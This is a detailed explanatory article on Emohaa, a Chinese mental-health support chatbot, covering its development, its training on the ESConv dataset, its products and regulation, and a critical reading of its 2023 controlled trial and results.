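# Emohaa, Lingxin Intelligence's emotional-support chatbot, and the studies of its effects

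## What Emohaa is, who made it and where it is used

Emohaa is a Chinese-language chatbot for people with low mood, anxiety or poor sleep. The Conversational AI (CoAI) group at Tsinghua University in Beijing built it with Beijing Lingxin Intelligent Technology, a company that grew out of the group. Its first public version ran inside WeChat, China's most popular social media app, and had two parts. CBT-Bot took users through scripted exercises from cognitive behavioral therapy and gave them set answers to choose from. ES-Bot let users write freely and composed its own replies. The Emohaa name has since also been used for a language model for outside developers and in publicity for counselling cabins in Chinese schools.

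### The shortage and the stigma

The case for building such a chatbot in China starts with a shortage of psychiatrists. *A chatbot for mental health support* (Sabour, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced Emohaa and reported its first controlled trial, cites an estimate of 36,610 psychiatrists in the country in 2018, or 2.6 per 100,000 people. A national survey had found that 16.57% of adults have a mental disorder other than dementia at some point in their lives. Anxiety disorders were the most common, affecting 4.98% of adults within a single year. The shortage extends to other mental health professions. *Can AI Therapists Read Your Mind?* (2026), a Caixin article on the Chinese market for these products, gives a World Health Organization figure of 8.6 mental health professionals per 100,000 people in China, compared with 111.92 in Japan and 223.76 in Germany.

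The other argument for a chatbot is that many people in China who could find a counsellor hesitate to go, because mental illness carries stigma and they do not want to burden others. A chatbot is available at any hour, costs little and cannot be burdened. Sabour and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which people were willing to tell a machine about their emotional problems.

Stigma is a better argument for Emohaa than the number of psychiatrists is. Psychiatrists treat serious illness, and Emohaa's makers do not offer it for that. They excluded people at risk of suicide from the trial and referred them to professional help, and the developer documentation for the later model includes advice to see a doctor about any severe problem. Emohaa could plausibly relieve the milder distress of people who would otherwise talk to nobody, and the number of psychiatrists is only a rough guide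 to how many such people there are.

### CBT, emotional support and helping skills

Cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT) is a psychotherapy that teaches people to notice and revise unhelpful thoughts and habits. Its premise is that thoughts, feelings and behavior affect one another, so changing one can change the others. Much of the work concerns automatic thoughts, which are quick interpretations of an event that often form before the person is aware of them. For example, someone whose friend doesn't answer a message may immediately assume the friend is angry. In a CBT exercise, they would write that thought down, look for other explanations and see whether their mood changes. Such steps are easy to script, which is probably one reason most mental health chatbots before Emohaa were based on CBT.

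CBT is a form of what the psychologist Bernard Rimé called cognitive support, which helps a person see a situation differently. He distinguished it from emotional support, which consists of validation and understanding and brings relief even if the person's view of the problem doesn't change. A student who has failed an exam gets cognitive support when someone asks her what one result really proves about her ability, and emotional support when someone tells her that her disappointment makes sense after so much work. Chatbots had provided little emotional support. Sabour and colleagues knew of only one earlier experiment that tested it, by Pauw and colleagues, and the virtual human in that experiment could produce only stock lines such as "I am sorry to hear that".

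The Emohaa team took its systematic account of how to give emotional support from the American psychologist Clara Hill, whose textbook *Helping Skills* trains counsellors. Hill's model has three stages: exploration, insight and action. The helper first draws out what the person feels, then works with them towards understanding it, and only then turns to what they might do. Each stage calls for particular skills, such as open questions and the reflection of feelings early on, and information or suggestions later. Having names for these skills is useful to a software team because annotators can label every reply in a conversation with the skill it uses, and a chatbot's model can learn from the labels. ESConv, a 2021 collection of English support conversations, follows this scheme, and ES-Bot learned from a translation of it.

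### From a research group to a company

The CoAI group's work on mental health grew out of broader research on how to make a computer's replies emotionally appropriate. In *Emotional Chatting Machine*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2017) presented a program designed to match its replies to a conversation in both emotion and content. According to Tsinghua University's feature on the group, *How can artificial intelligence manage emotional conversations?*, the program learned from 23,000 sentences from the Chinese blogging service Weibo, which annotators had labelled by hand for emotions such as anger, sadness and disgust. The program attracted news coverage around the world, but it had no therapeutic purpose, and nobody had tested whether talking to it helped users.

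Minlie Huang, one of the program's authors, is a computer scientist who leads the CoAI group and founded Lingxin. Yang (2023), in *Lingxin Intelligence Completes the PreA round of Financing*, dates the company to 2021, and TechNode's *Chinese tech firm Zhipu AI reportedly acquires AI startup Ling Xin Intelligence* (2023) specifies late 2021. TechNode names Huang alone as founder, while Tsinghua University says he launched the company with another researcher from the university to bring the group's chatbot models to market. The trial paper declares that four of its eight authors, including Huang, worked for Lingxin.

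Lingxin's current ownership is less certain. On September 22, 2023, the Chinese business outlet 36Kr reported that Zhipu AI, a large language model developer founded by Tsinghua alumni in 2019, had bought all of the company. TechNode, which relayed the report, added that Zhipu had already invested in Lingxin in 2021 and 2023, and that an unnamed insider valued the company at hundreds of millions of yuan. The way Zhipu later presented Emohaa is equally consistent with a purchase or a licence. Lingxin has kept its name, and in May 2026 Caixin still described it as Huang's company, with its own products.

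Huang told Tsinghua University, while the trial was still a preprint, that the chatbot's goal is "to alleviate the user's emotional and mental health problems" so that people function better. He did not want users to depend on a chatbot or think of it as their best friend. He wanted it to help them identify a problem and work out a solution, and so get on better with the people around them. He expected support to become cheaper and easier to get at a time when services are overstretched. He also thought that chatbots should work under human supervision for now, and he conceded that it was not yet clear how anyone would check whether they were displacing human contact.

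### Products and deployment

The WeChat version and the model that Zhipu offered to developers are both demonstrably Emohaa. Lingxin's other products are either more loosely connected to it or have no documented connection.

The WeChat version came first. In a paper submitted in December 2022, Sabour and colleagues describe both CBT-Bot and ES-Bot as open to the public on WeChat. Neither they nor Tsinghua University say how many people outside the trial have used the bots.

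Lingxin was already shifting its commercial focus elsewhere. In December 2022 it released AI Utopia, a website where users type a short description of a character and then chat with it. Yang calls this the company's first product, and later mentions Emohaa as an "emotional healing robot" behind a partnership with Haoxinqing, a Chinese psychology platform. The partners produced what Lingxin billed as China's first digital human for psychological companionship. Emohaa may well have generated the digital human's dialogue, but Yang's wording is unclear on this.

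The companion app AiU followed in the summer of 2023. 郑 (2023), in *聆心智能发布超拟人大模型,使AI兼具“智商”与“情商*, an August report for the Chinese news site Huanqiu, describes it as a community where people create AI characters, chat with them freely and shape them over time, while the characters remember what their users like. AiU was in internal testing at the time. It runs on CharacterGLM, a role-playing model that Lingxin developed on top of Zhipu's technology. The report's only link between AiU and Emohaa is the CoAI group's general experience with empathetic dialogue. Lingxin co-founder Zheng Shuliang told 郑 that such characters would meet users' emotional needs for chat and company, which is close to the friendship that Huang, speaking earlier about Emohaa, did not want people to seek in a support chatbot. Findings about either product should not be assumed to apply to the other.

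By November 2025, developers could use an Emohaa model through the platform of Zhipu (智谱 AI). Zhipu's documentation describes it as the company's own professional counselling model, grounded in Hill's theory. It cost 15 yuan per million tokens (words or fragments of words). The model handles only text and can take in about 8,000 tokens at once. ES-Bot could take in 128 words at the time of the trial, so the model on sale cannot be the one that participants used, or at least not in the same form. It is unclear how much of the trial's result applies to it.

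The same documentation warns that Emohaa cannot replace professional therapy, but the sample code below the warning gives the model the role of a "professional psychological counsellor" and has it answer an office worker who is often anxious. A developer who copied the sample would have a product that introduces itself as a professional counsellor despite the warning. Other Chinese firms are more careful with their wording. According to Caixin, makers of consumer apps deliberately avoid the word "counselling" and call their products companions for mild distress.

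Schools have become the main market. Caixin reports that individual users bring in little money, so companies have turned to institutions. Government policy has helped them. China Policy's *MoE backs AI-powered 'psychological assistants'* reports that on October 24, 2025, the Ministry of Education issued ten measures on the mental health of primary and secondary students, including one that encourages local authorities to explore AI psychological assistants.

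Lingxin's product for this market is the AI Space Station, a soundproofed cabin where students can talk to an AI system at any hour. The system is supposed to keep students anonymous and raise an alert in a crisis, but it is hard to see how it could fully do both, since somebody has to learn which student needs help. In December 2025 Huang said the company's agent had screened 150,000 students at several schools in four days. This company figure doesn't show how many students the system flagged or how often it was right. Caixin does not identify Emohaa as the model inside the cabins.

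A cabin with a very similar name, the Xiaozhi Lingxin AI Space Station, has a closer documented link to Emohaa. Hunan Anzhi Network Technology, a Changsha company that sells technology to schools, makes it. *已服务超5000所学校！安智科技“小智AI空间站”倾听孩子心声* (周, 2026), a local news report from July 2026, says the cabin resulted from a collaboration with the team behind Emohaa. It is unclear whether this is the same product as Lingxin's cabin under a partner's brand, and the collaboration does not establish that the Emohaa model writes the replies.

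The cabin in the report holds one small sofa, a keyboard and a screen. The student logs in with a face scan and can talk to an AI agent, keep a mood diary, take an assessment or do a meditation exercise. When the reporter chose the topic of bullying, the screen showed simple questions, such as whether classmates had ever called the student names or grabbed their schoolbag. If the agent detects signs of risk, it sends a warning to a platform for teachers. Anzhi's project manager says only staff authorised by the school, usually the psychology teacher, can see the conclusions, although according to the article, parents will also be told of potential problems. Because teachers receive the warnings, the cabin is closer to the human supervision Huang asked for than a chatbot on a private phone is. But this also means the school may learn something of what a child confides in the cabin.

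Anzhi says it has served six million students and teachers at more than 5,000 schools in hundreds of cities. That averages about 1,200 people per school, roughly everyone there, so "served" probably means that a person's school has the product. Fewer people must have talked to it, and Anzhi has not said how many.

### The rules on human-like AI services

China now regulates products of this kind. Its internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025. On April 10, 2026, it and four other departments issued the final version, the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Humanized Interactive Services. The measures took effect in July 2026. According to Caixin's summary, providers must detect extreme emotional swings in users, respond with psychological comfort and, where necessary, alert an emergency contact.

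That is more than the 2022 version of Emohaa did. When ES-Bot detected signs of suicidal thinking, it recommended services that could help, with their contact details, and left the user to contact them. A provider that has to alert somebody else must know who the user is and whom to contact. A school with a face-scan login has that information, but an anonymous chat service may not. Under the new regime, the developer of a model can be liable as well as the company that deploys it, which matters to both when one firm supplies the model and another builds the product, as with Zhipu's Emohaa.

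The measures leave these chatbots and other consumer products for emotional support outside China's medical device rules, which apply to software that treats illness. Caixin gives an example of such software: WL-iCBT, Wonder Lab's digital CBT program for depression, which psychiatrists prescribe alongside other treatment. In December 2025, it became the first digital depression treatment in China to obtain a Class III certificate.

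## How Emohaa produces its exercises and replies

In the 2022 version of Emohaa, CBT-Bot displayed only what the developers had written in advance, which made it predictable but limited. ES-Bot could respond to any topic but might respond badly.

### CBT-Bot's exercises

New users first chose from set options in a short conversation that introduced CBT and explained how to use the platform. CBT-Bot then offered two kinds of exercise.

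The first was guided expressive writing, with more than 20 exercises on various topics. In each one, the user filled in a diary entry part by part, with instructions at every step. Sabour and colleagues based the exercises on findings that writing about stressful or emotional events improves physical and psychological health, in patients and in other people. The benefit is supposed to come from the writing itself, so CBT-Bot did not need to interpret what the user wrote.

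The other kind trained users to deal with automatic thoughts. *Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, the preprint of the trial paper (Sabour, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), illustrates this exercise in six steps. CBT-Bot presented a hypothetical scenario, asked the user to take the perspective of the person in it, and then asked how that person should approach the situation. The user answered and rated their confidence in the answer. CBT-Bot then showed the correct answer and a new way of looking at the scenario. Finally, the user reported their mood and described their emotions with words from a fixed list.

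In the usual CBT exercise, people examine a thought of their own. A made-up scenario is easier to script because the developers can decide on the right answer beforehand, but users must then apply the lesson to their own lives, where the right answer is often less clear. The mood report was meant to show whether the exercises worked, but the team describes collecting it only after an exercise, and a single rating can't show whether someone's mood has changed.

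Trial participants complained mostly about practical problems. They mentioned bugs and lags 14 times, unclear instructions 12 times, and a shortage of exercises and options 11 times. One user lost all their progress by accidentally closing the app. Many felt overwhelmed by the number of writing categories, and some thought the topics had little to do with real life. The developers could fix most of this by repairing the app and writing better material. ES-Bot's problems were harder to fix because they came from its model and training data.

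### The conversations ES-Bot learned from

ES-Bot was trained on ESConv, the English dataset that Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) presented in *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems*. Existing collections from forums and social media consisted mostly of single replies or very short exchanges, and the people replying had no training in giving support. The CoAI group and its American collaborators therefore paid online workers to hold new conversations in which one person sought help and another gave it. In about three quarters of these conversations, the help-seeker discussed a current problem.

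Applicants for the supporter role first had to pass a tutorial with eleven short lessons and quizzes, and only 425 of 5,449 did. Before each chat, the help-seeker chose one of five problems and one of seven emotions, rated the emotion's intensity from 1 to 5 and described the situation. The supporter did not see this information. Before writing a message, the supporter chose a support strategy, which is a labelled type of helping reply. The help-seeker rated the supporter's messages after every second one, and rated the emotion's intensity again at the end of the chat.

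The team collected 2,472 conversations. It discarded those that the help-seeker had not finished or that had fewer than 16 messages, leaving 1,342. A program then checked the ratings and message lengths, and 1,053 conversations passed. These averaged about 30 messages and 23 minutes.

In these conversations, the average intensity of the help-seeker's emotion fell from 4.04 to 2.14. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the support was effective, but one criterion for keeping a conversation was a fall of at least one point. This selection exaggerates the effect, and it means ES-Bot learned almost entirely from conversations that had gone well. A later project, *ESC-Skills* (2026), added 196 unsuccessful conversations to 910 from ESConv so that a system could also learn from failures.

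ESConv adapts Hill's model of helping. Its version has three stages, which are exploration, comforting and action. Liu and colleagues replaced Hill's insight stage with comforting because reinterpreting someone's behavior and feelings is difficult and risky for an inexperienced helper. They also left out the skill of challenging, in which a counsellor points out contradictions or irrational beliefs. They wanted to imitate support from friends and family more than professional counselling. Emohaa handled the questioning of beliefs through CBT-Bot's scripts rather than ES-Bot.

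The dataset has eight strategy labels, including one for everything that doesn't fit elsewhere:

| Support strategy | What the supporter does | Share of supporter messages |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Asks about the problem, ideally with open questions | 20.9% |
| Restatement or paraphrasing | Puts the person's account more concisely | 5.9% |
| Reflection of feelings | Describes what the person feels | 7.8% |
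| Self-disclosure | Shares a similar experience or emotion | 9.4% |
| Affirmation and reassurance | Points out strengths and encourages | 16.1% |
| Providing suggestions | Proposes a change without giving orders | 15.6% |
| Information | Offers facts, opinions or resources, or answers questions | 6.1% |
| Others | Exchanges pleasantries or gives other support | 18.1% |

Supporters tended to ask questions early and make suggestions later, and they offered comfort throughout. The labels are fairly broad. *ESC-Skills* divides the same behavior into 17 types of action.

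### What the human evaluation of ESConv found

Liu and colleagues tested the dataset by training a small version of BlenderBot, an English chatbot model, to predict a strategy and then write a reply that fits it. They recruited people online to chat with this model and a second one and say which they preferred. Each comparison covered 100 conversations.

People preferred the trained model to the original BlenderBot by 73 to 20, with the rest ties. They also preferred it to a version that chose strategies at random, by 56 to 36, which suggests that the timing of strategies matters. Its lead over a version trained on the same conversations without strategy labels was smaller, at 51 to 34. People found the model with labels better at comforting them, but its leads in identifying problems and making suggestions were too small to be reliable. Most of the improvement thus came from training on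 the conversations, though the labels also helped. The evaluation measured only which bot people preferred, so it can't show whether either improved their mental health.

In one of the paper's sample conversations, a user says that a friend drinks too much and wonders about breaking off contact for a while. The trained model replies that this is a great idea and that it would do the same. Later it says it was "in the same situation". Self-disclosure makes sense for a human supporter, but it is a weakness in a chatbot, which has to make up the experience. Sabour and colleagues list self-disclosure among the strategies in ES-Bot's training data and do not mention removing it, so ES-Bot may have made similar claims.

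ESConv has nevertheless become a standard resource. *Before and After ChatGPT* (2026), a review of dialogue systems for emotional support, counted 330 citations of ESConv by June 2025.

### From translated conversations to a Chinese reply

To use ESConv in Chinese, the Emohaa team had an English major with a background in psychology translate the conversations. Another student translated the Chinese back into English, presumably without seeing the original, and three professionals compared the versions and decided on the final text. This procedure, called back-translation, is good at exposing changes in meaning. ESConv contains 31,410 messages, and Sabour and colleagues do not report how many errors the check found.

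ES-Bot started from EVA2.0, a Chinese dialogue model that the CoAI group had already built, because a thousand conversations are enough to adjust a language model but far too few to teach it Chinese. Gu, Wen and colleagues (*EVA2.0*, 2022) report training the model on about 400 million conversations, mostly from social media, with others from sources such as film subtitles, novels and question-and-answer pages. They filtered out vulgar language, personal information and replies that had little to do with the preceding message. In their tests, the model outperformed the other open Chinese dialogue models they compared it with.

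EVA2.0 came in three sizes, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Sabour and colleagues do not specify which size they used. A later review, *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, gives 2.8 billion, but it also describes the three-week trial as lasting eight weeks, so its entry on Emohaa may be unreliable.

Gu and colleagues compared a version of the model trained only on conversations with one trained on long documents beforehand. The conversation-only version answered 16% of a set of common-knowledge questions correctly, and the other answered 50%. They kept the conversation-only version because it was better at conversation. That was a reasonable choice for small talk, but it made the information strategy risky in a support chatbot, where a user might ask about sleep or medication.

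ES-Bot produced each reply in two steps. It first chose a support strategy from the conversation so far, and then wrote a reply that fitted both the conversation and the strategy. Liu and colleagues express the same idea as a probability. If *c* is the conversation, *s* the strategy and *r* the reply, then

P(*s*, *r* | *c*) = P(*s* | *c*) × P(*r* | *c*, *s*).

The first term on the right is the probability of choosing a strategy given the conversation. The second is the probability of a reply given the conversation and that strategy. In their models, a marker for the strategy came before the reply, and the model generated the reply piece by piece, using the marker and what it had already written. Sabour and colleagues describe ES-Bot only in outline, but it probably worked in much the same way.

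ES-Bot used a separate model to check messages for signs of suicidal thoughts and decide when to give a user contact details for help. For this model, the team cites RoBERTa, a language model that developers often adapt to classify text. The safeguard was necessary because users could type anything and, as Gu and colleagues acknowledge, dialogue models can ignore suicide risk. Huang told Tsinghua University that methods for detecting depression and suicidal ideation had shown promising results. But the trial paper doesn't report what data the classifier was trained on, how many suicidal messages it missed or how often it raised a false alarm. There is also no way to tell how well it handled users who hinted at suicide without mentioning death, an obvious difficulty for such a model.

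Suppose a user writes, "My manager tore my report apart in front of everyone, and I haven't slept properly since." The classifier finds no sign of suicidal thinking, and ES-Bot selects a strategy based on the message and the earlier conversation. This early on, it might well ask a question, such as "What did she say that bothers you most?" If it chose to make a suggestion instead, it might recommend deep breathing before bed, which is relevant but could seem dismissive before the user has explained what happened. If the user also said that they no longer wanted to be alive, the classifier should detect this and ES-Bot should give contact details. Sabour and colleagues do not say whether these details replaced the usual reply or accompanied it.

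### Forgotten turns and rigid replies

Messages in ESConv average about 18 words, so ES-Bot's 128-word limit could hold roughly seven of them. The average session in the trial lasted 17 turns. If the user in the example wrote "I have to present to her again tomorrow" a dozen messages later, ES-Bot would no longer have the message about the manager and could not work out who "her" was.

Participants reported that ES-Bot forgot what they had said earlier, and Sabour and colleagues say the input limit is probably the main reason. The CoAI group had met this problem before, when Liu and colleagues chose a small version of BlenderBot because the larger versions had a limit of 128, which made their replies less coherent. The team may have accepted the same limit in EVA2.0 because it had few strong Chinese models to choose from. Sabour and colleagues suggest adding a module that summarizes earlier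 turns. EVA2.0 could also contradict itself over a short stretch, which a longer input limit would not necessarily fix. In one of Gu and colleagues' examples, it said it liked the north and then denied it.

The most common specific complaint about ES-Bot was that conversations were rigid, which came up 10 times. Unrelated or out-of-context replies came up eight times. Three comments concerned its inability to understand images, video or audio, and two concerned its lack of initiative. These numbers are substantial because only 31 people rated ES-Bot. Fourteen of them said it needed to become less rigid.

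Forgetting explains some of the unrelated replies, but rigidity probably has other causes. In ESConv, certain strategies have characteristic phrases, such as "it sounds" for restatement and "understand how" for reflection of feelings. A model trained on a thousand of its conversations may learn the phrases more readily than the judgment behind them. Nobody has tested this explanation on ES-Bot.

### What translated strategies may miss in China

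EVA2.0 learned its Chinese from Chinese speakers, so ES-Bot's replies could sound natural even when their strategy came from an English conversation. Back-translation can confirm that a Chinese sentence means the same as the English one, but not that a Chinese supporter would have said it at that point.

In one ESConv conversation, for example, the supporter suggests talking to parents or a close friend. This is sensible advice in many situations, but for someone in China who keeps quiet for fear of burdening others, a better reply might start with that fear. Huang told Tsinghua University that cultures differ in how they express empathy, humor and sarcasm, and that models would have to learn these differences over time.

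The topics in ESConv also differ from those in the trial. Help-seekers in ESConv chose from ongoing depression, a job crisis, a breakup, problems with friends and academic pressure. The dataset has no category for raising children or for conflict with parents. In the trial, the word for "children" appeared in 7.7% of conversations. ES-Bot could still respond to a worried parent, but it had few examples of how to support one.

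None of this shows that ES-Bot gave culturally inappropriate support. The published complaints do not mention it, and Sabour and colleagues did not compare ES-Bot's strategies with those of Chinese supporters. This comparison would be fairly easy to do by having Chinese counsellors read the same conversations and choose strategies without seeing ES-Bot's choices.

### The later version

Emohaa seems to be a different system in more recent trials. *Generated AI-informed Intervention (Emohaa) vs Group ACT vs WL on Emotional Distress*, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's record of a 2024 trial, calls it "a generated AI model". A fuller copy of the record from Syfrah (2024) describes weekly 30-minute WeChat conversations for six weeks, with free use in between. It doesn't mention scripted CBT exercises, so the later Emohaa appears to continue the ES-Bot half of the original.

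The ClinicalTrials.Veeva record of the 2025 trial, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Intervention and Individual Psychological Counseling on Emotional Distress*, refers to "fine-tuned large language models", which are general-purpose models trained further for a particular task. It describes the support as non-directive, meaning that the chatbot follows the user's lead and does not steer them towards a solution. That would differ from ESConv, where about one supporter message in six is a suggestion. A non-directive approach is also hard to reconcile with the description of the model that Zhipu AI sells, which lists guiding users towards an optimistic state of mind as a core ability.

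The trial probably used this model. Tundra Space's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Intervention and Individual Psychological Counseling on Emotional Distress*, another copy of the 2025 record, describes Emohaa in nearly the same terms as Zhipu, including Hill's theory, listening, emotional mirroring and empathy. Zhipu's model has a far higher input limit than ES-Bot had, so it should lose much less of the earlier conversation. Zhipu advises developers to describe the user to the model and give the chatbot a role, so the same model may behave differently in different products.

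Zhipu's documentation and the trial records do not identify the underlying model, its size or its training data. They also do not specify whether the model still learns from ESConv or still chooses a strategy before it replies. Most seriously, they include no test results for how the later Emohaa responds to suicidal users, and they do not mention whether it still has a separate classifier. The trial records also give no version number, so the 2024 and 2025 trials may have tested different models.

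## The 2023 controlled trial: design and results

Sabour and colleagues tested the original Emohaa in a randomized controlled trial with three groups. One group used only CBT-Bot, another used both bots, and the third was put on a waiting list and got no treatment during the trial. The researchers expected Emohaa to reduce depression, anxiety, insomnia and negative affect, meaning unpleasant emotions such as guilt and irritability. They also measured positive affect, but their hypothesis didn't cover it.

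The results appeared in *Frontiers in Digital Health* on May 4, 2023. Three of the eight authors contributed to the design and data collection, and two of those three worked for Lingxin. Sabour and colleagues credit the statistical analysis to Wen Zhang of Beijing Normal University. The university's review board approved the study.

### Recruitment and assignment

The team made an online poster and asked colleagues and friends to share it on platforms such as WeChat and Weibo. Applicants had to be at least 18, able to use a smartphone, free of physical illness and not currently in therapy. They didn't need a diagnosis or a minimum level of distress, so the trial could include people who had few symptoms at the start. Sabour and colleagues acknowledge that people connected to those who shared the poster were more likely to take part. They think this may have contributed to the high proportion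 of women, who made up 190 of the 247 people in the main analysis.

Of the 412 people who registered, 301 met the criteria. A research assistant who did not know the purpose of the study gave them codes in the order they had made contact, and the team then assigned them to groups at random. The paper doesn't explain how the team generated the random assignment. The team put 30 more people on the waiting list than in either Emohaa group because it expected some to drop out during the long wait.

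The team then gave everyone a first survey. Its depression questionnaire asks about thoughts of self-harm or of being better off dead, and the team excluded 16 people whose answers suggested a risk of suicide. Another 38 people did not complete the survey, which left 247 participants, with 72 in the CBT-Bot group, 70 in the Emohaa (Full) group and 105 on the waiting list.

These participants were 31 years old on average and had worked for about eight years. The groups did not differ significantly in age, gender or any starting score. The waiting-list group began with somewhat less depression, negative affect and insomnia than the Emohaa groups, and these differences were fairly close to significance (p = 0.061 to 0.088).

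### Three weeks of daily tasks

For 21 days, both Emohaa groups had to complete at least one automatic-thoughts exercise and one guided diary entry in CBT-Bot every day. The Emohaa (Full) group also had to talk to ES-Bot at least once a day, for five to ten turns. Participants could choose any topic and continue longer if they liked. The team suggested events such as a breakup or problems at work, and anything that made participants angry, sad or anxious. It asked them not to reveal their names, addresses or other identifying details. People on the waiting list were to receive a mindfulness program after a month.

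No group used ES-Bot alone, so the trial can't show what ES-Bot does by itself. Sabour and colleagues thought a direct comparison of the two bots would be inappropriate because language models still had trouble writing coherent and fluent replies, so they tested whether ES-Bot added anything to CBT-Bot. The Emohaa (Full) group also had more to do each day, so any advantage it had could have come from the extra time and attention rather than from emotional support.

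Every three days, the team checked how much each participant had used the bots, contacted those who had fallen behind, and required them to do the missing tasks. It also reviewed the ES-Bot conversations. At the first check, it found that 3 of 34 participants had sent the same message repeatedly to reach the required length, and it had them redo those conversations. Members of the public who used Emohaa on WeChat had no such supervision, and Sabour and colleagues concede that the trial's daily requirements would be impractical in ordinary life.

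### The four questionnaires

Participants filled in four questionnaires before the program and again the day after it ended. All four rely on self-reports, so they measure symptoms but do not establish a diagnosis.

The PHQ-9 measures depression with nine questions about how often a person has had symptoms in the past two weeks, so the final survey covered roughly the last two of the three weeks. *Emotional State of Chinese Healthcare Workers During COVID-19 Pandemic*, which also used the PHQ-9, gives its usual range as 0 to 27 and reports that earlier studies had validated it in various Chinese populations. A score of 10 or more is a common threshold for identifying probable major depression. The published trial paper scores each answer from 1 to 4 instead of 0 to 3, so totals can run from 9 to 36 and the usual thresholds do not apply directly.

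The GAD-7 measures anxiety over the same two-week period. It has seven questions with the same four answers, so scores in the trial could range from 7 to 28.

The PANAS lists 20 emotions, which people rate on a five-point scale. Ten are positive, such as enthusiastic and proud, and ten are negative, such as upset and irritable. The two sets produce separate scores, so someone can score high or low on both. A higher score is better for the positive emotions and worse for the negative ones.

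The ISI has seven questions about insomnia, covering topics such as difficulty falling and staying asleep, how much this interferes with the day and how much it worries the person. *Methods for Assessment of Sleep and Circadian Rhythms in Cardiovascular Research* calls it the most widely used clinical questionnaire for insomnia screening and says scores normally range from 0 to 28. The trial paper again describes answers scored from 1 to 4.

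Participants answered related questions within each questionnaire fairly consistently. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this consistency with a maximum of 1, was between 0.78 and 0.88 for every scale in both surveys.

### Dropouts and the two analyses

Only 134 of the 247 participants supplied data at the end: 38 of the 72 in the CBT-Bot group, 31 of the 70 in the Emohaa (Full) group and 65 of the 105 on the waiting list. The Emohaa (Full) group, which had the most to do, lost more than half its members, while the waiting list lost 38%. Those who left and those who stayed had not differed significantly at the start in age, gender, years of work or any questionnaire score.

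Sabour and colleagues used an intention-to-treat analysis as their main analysis, which keeps dropouts in the groups they were assigned to. It covered the 247 people who had completed the first survey, and it filled in missing final scores by carrying the last observation forward. If someone scored 18 for depression at the start and then dropped out, the analysis gave them 18 at the end as well. Sabour and colleagues call this method relatively conservative. They also ran a completer analysis, which included only the 134 people with final data.

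Both analyses rely on a group-by-time test, which compares the average change in the three groups. Its p-value is the probability of seeing differences at least as large as those observed if the groups had really changed by the same amount. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as significant. A significant result indicates that the three groups did not all change equally, but further tests are needed to show which ones differed.

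### Results at the end of the program

The table gives the average scores before and after the 21 days in the intention-to-treat analysis. Lower scores are better for every measure except positive affect.

| Outcome | CBT-Bot (72 people) | Emohaa (Full) (70 people) | Waiting list (105 people) | Group-by-time test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression (PHQ-9) | 17.32 → 16.15 | 16.64 → 15.15 | 15.67 → 16.65 | F = 6.26, p = 0.002 |
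| Anxiety (GAD-7) | 16.72 → 14.69 | 16.34 → 14.12 | 15.83 → 14.45 | F = 0.60, p = 0.556 |
| Positive affect (PANAS) | 24.28 → 24.30 | 25.69 → 23.68 | 24.47 → 24.21 | F = 1.58, p = 0.208 |
| Negative affect (PANAS) | 23.33 → 21.07 | 22.98 → 20.81 | 21.25 → 22.89 | F = 6.09, p = 0.003 |
| Insomnia (ISI) | 17.22 → 15.29 | 17.05 → 16.31 | 15.53 → 15.97 | F = 3.69, p = 0.026 |

The paper gives the p-value for positive affect as 1.208, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1. The F value of 1.58 corresponds to a p-value of 0.208.

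Depression scores fell by 1.17 points in the CBT-Bot group and by 1.49 in the Emohaa (Full) group, which used both bots, and rose by 0.98 on the waiting list. Each change was significant on its own. Compared with the waiting list, CBT-Bot users did 2.15 points better and Emohaa (Full) users did 2.47 points better on a 27-point scale. The rise on the waiting list accounts for between 40% and 46% of Emohaa's advantage, and improvement among Emohaa users accounts for the rest.

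Negative affect followed a similar pattern. It fell by 2.26 points in the CBT-Bot group and 2.17 in the Emohaa (Full) group, which used both bots, and rose by 1.64 on the waiting list. Insomnia fell by 1.93 points in the CBT-Bot group but only 0.74 in the Emohaa (Full) group, which was not quite significant (p = 0.055). Most of the evidence that Emohaa helps with sleep during the program therefore comes from the scripted exercises.

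Anxiety fell by 2.03 and 2.22 points in the two Emohaa groups and by 1.38 points in the waiting-list group, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance. Positive affect fell by 2.01 points among people who used both bots and hardly changed in the other groups.

The significant effects were fairly small. Sabour and colleagues report eta squared, which in this test is the share of the variation in participants' changes that their group accounts for. It was 5.0% for depression, 4.8% for negative affect and 2.4% for insomnia. By the usual rule of thumb, 1% is small, 6% is medium and 14% is large. The team had calculated that it needed 102 participants for a 90% chance of detecting a large effect. The trial had more than twice that many, so it could detect smaller effects.

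### How the completers differed

Emohaa appeared considerably more effective among the 134 people who finished the trial. Group membership accounted for 23% of the variation in depression changes and 16% of the variation in negative affect changes. The effect on insomnia was smaller but again significant (p = 0.031), and there was again no significant effect on positive affect.

The analyses differ most on anxiety. Among completers, it fell significantly in both Emohaa groups and stayed the same in the waiting-list group, and the group-by-time test was significant (p < 0.001). The journal article gives an F value of 45.04 for this test, but the 2022 preprint by Sabour and colleagues gives that value for the change over time in all participants together. Its value for the comparison between groups is 12.01, which is still highly significant.

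Sabour and colleagues suggest that the effect on anxiety disappears from the main analysis because anxiety declined strongly in all three groups and the stricter method made the differences between them less visible. That is hard to reconcile with their finding that anxiety did not change among waiting-list participants who completed the study. They don't list anxiety as an outcome that Emohaa improved, and they describe only the effects on depression, negative affect and insomnia as robust.

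### Whether ES-Bot added anything

At the end of the program, the two Emohaa groups did not differ significantly on any of the five outcomes. The group that used both bots had improved slightly more on depression (p = 0.386 for the comparison). Adding open conversation to the exercises therefore had no detectable benefit over three weeks.

The case for ES-Bot rests instead on a follow-up survey. The paper dates it to one month after the experiment ended in one passage and three weeks after the second survey in another. Only 16 people from the CBT-Bot group and 27 from the Emohaa (Full) group replied. The follow-up had no untreated comparison group because people on the waiting list had by then received other help.

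At follow-up, the Emohaa groups had again changed by similar amounts in depression, anxiety and both kinds of affect, but they differed in insomnia (p = 0.043). Insomnia had returned to its original level in the CBT-Bot group and had continued to improve in the Emohaa (Full) group. Sabour and colleagues again used an intention-to-treat analysis, although 99 of the 142 people in these groups had not answered the follow-up survey. They do not report the average scores, so the size of the difference in insomnia is unknown.

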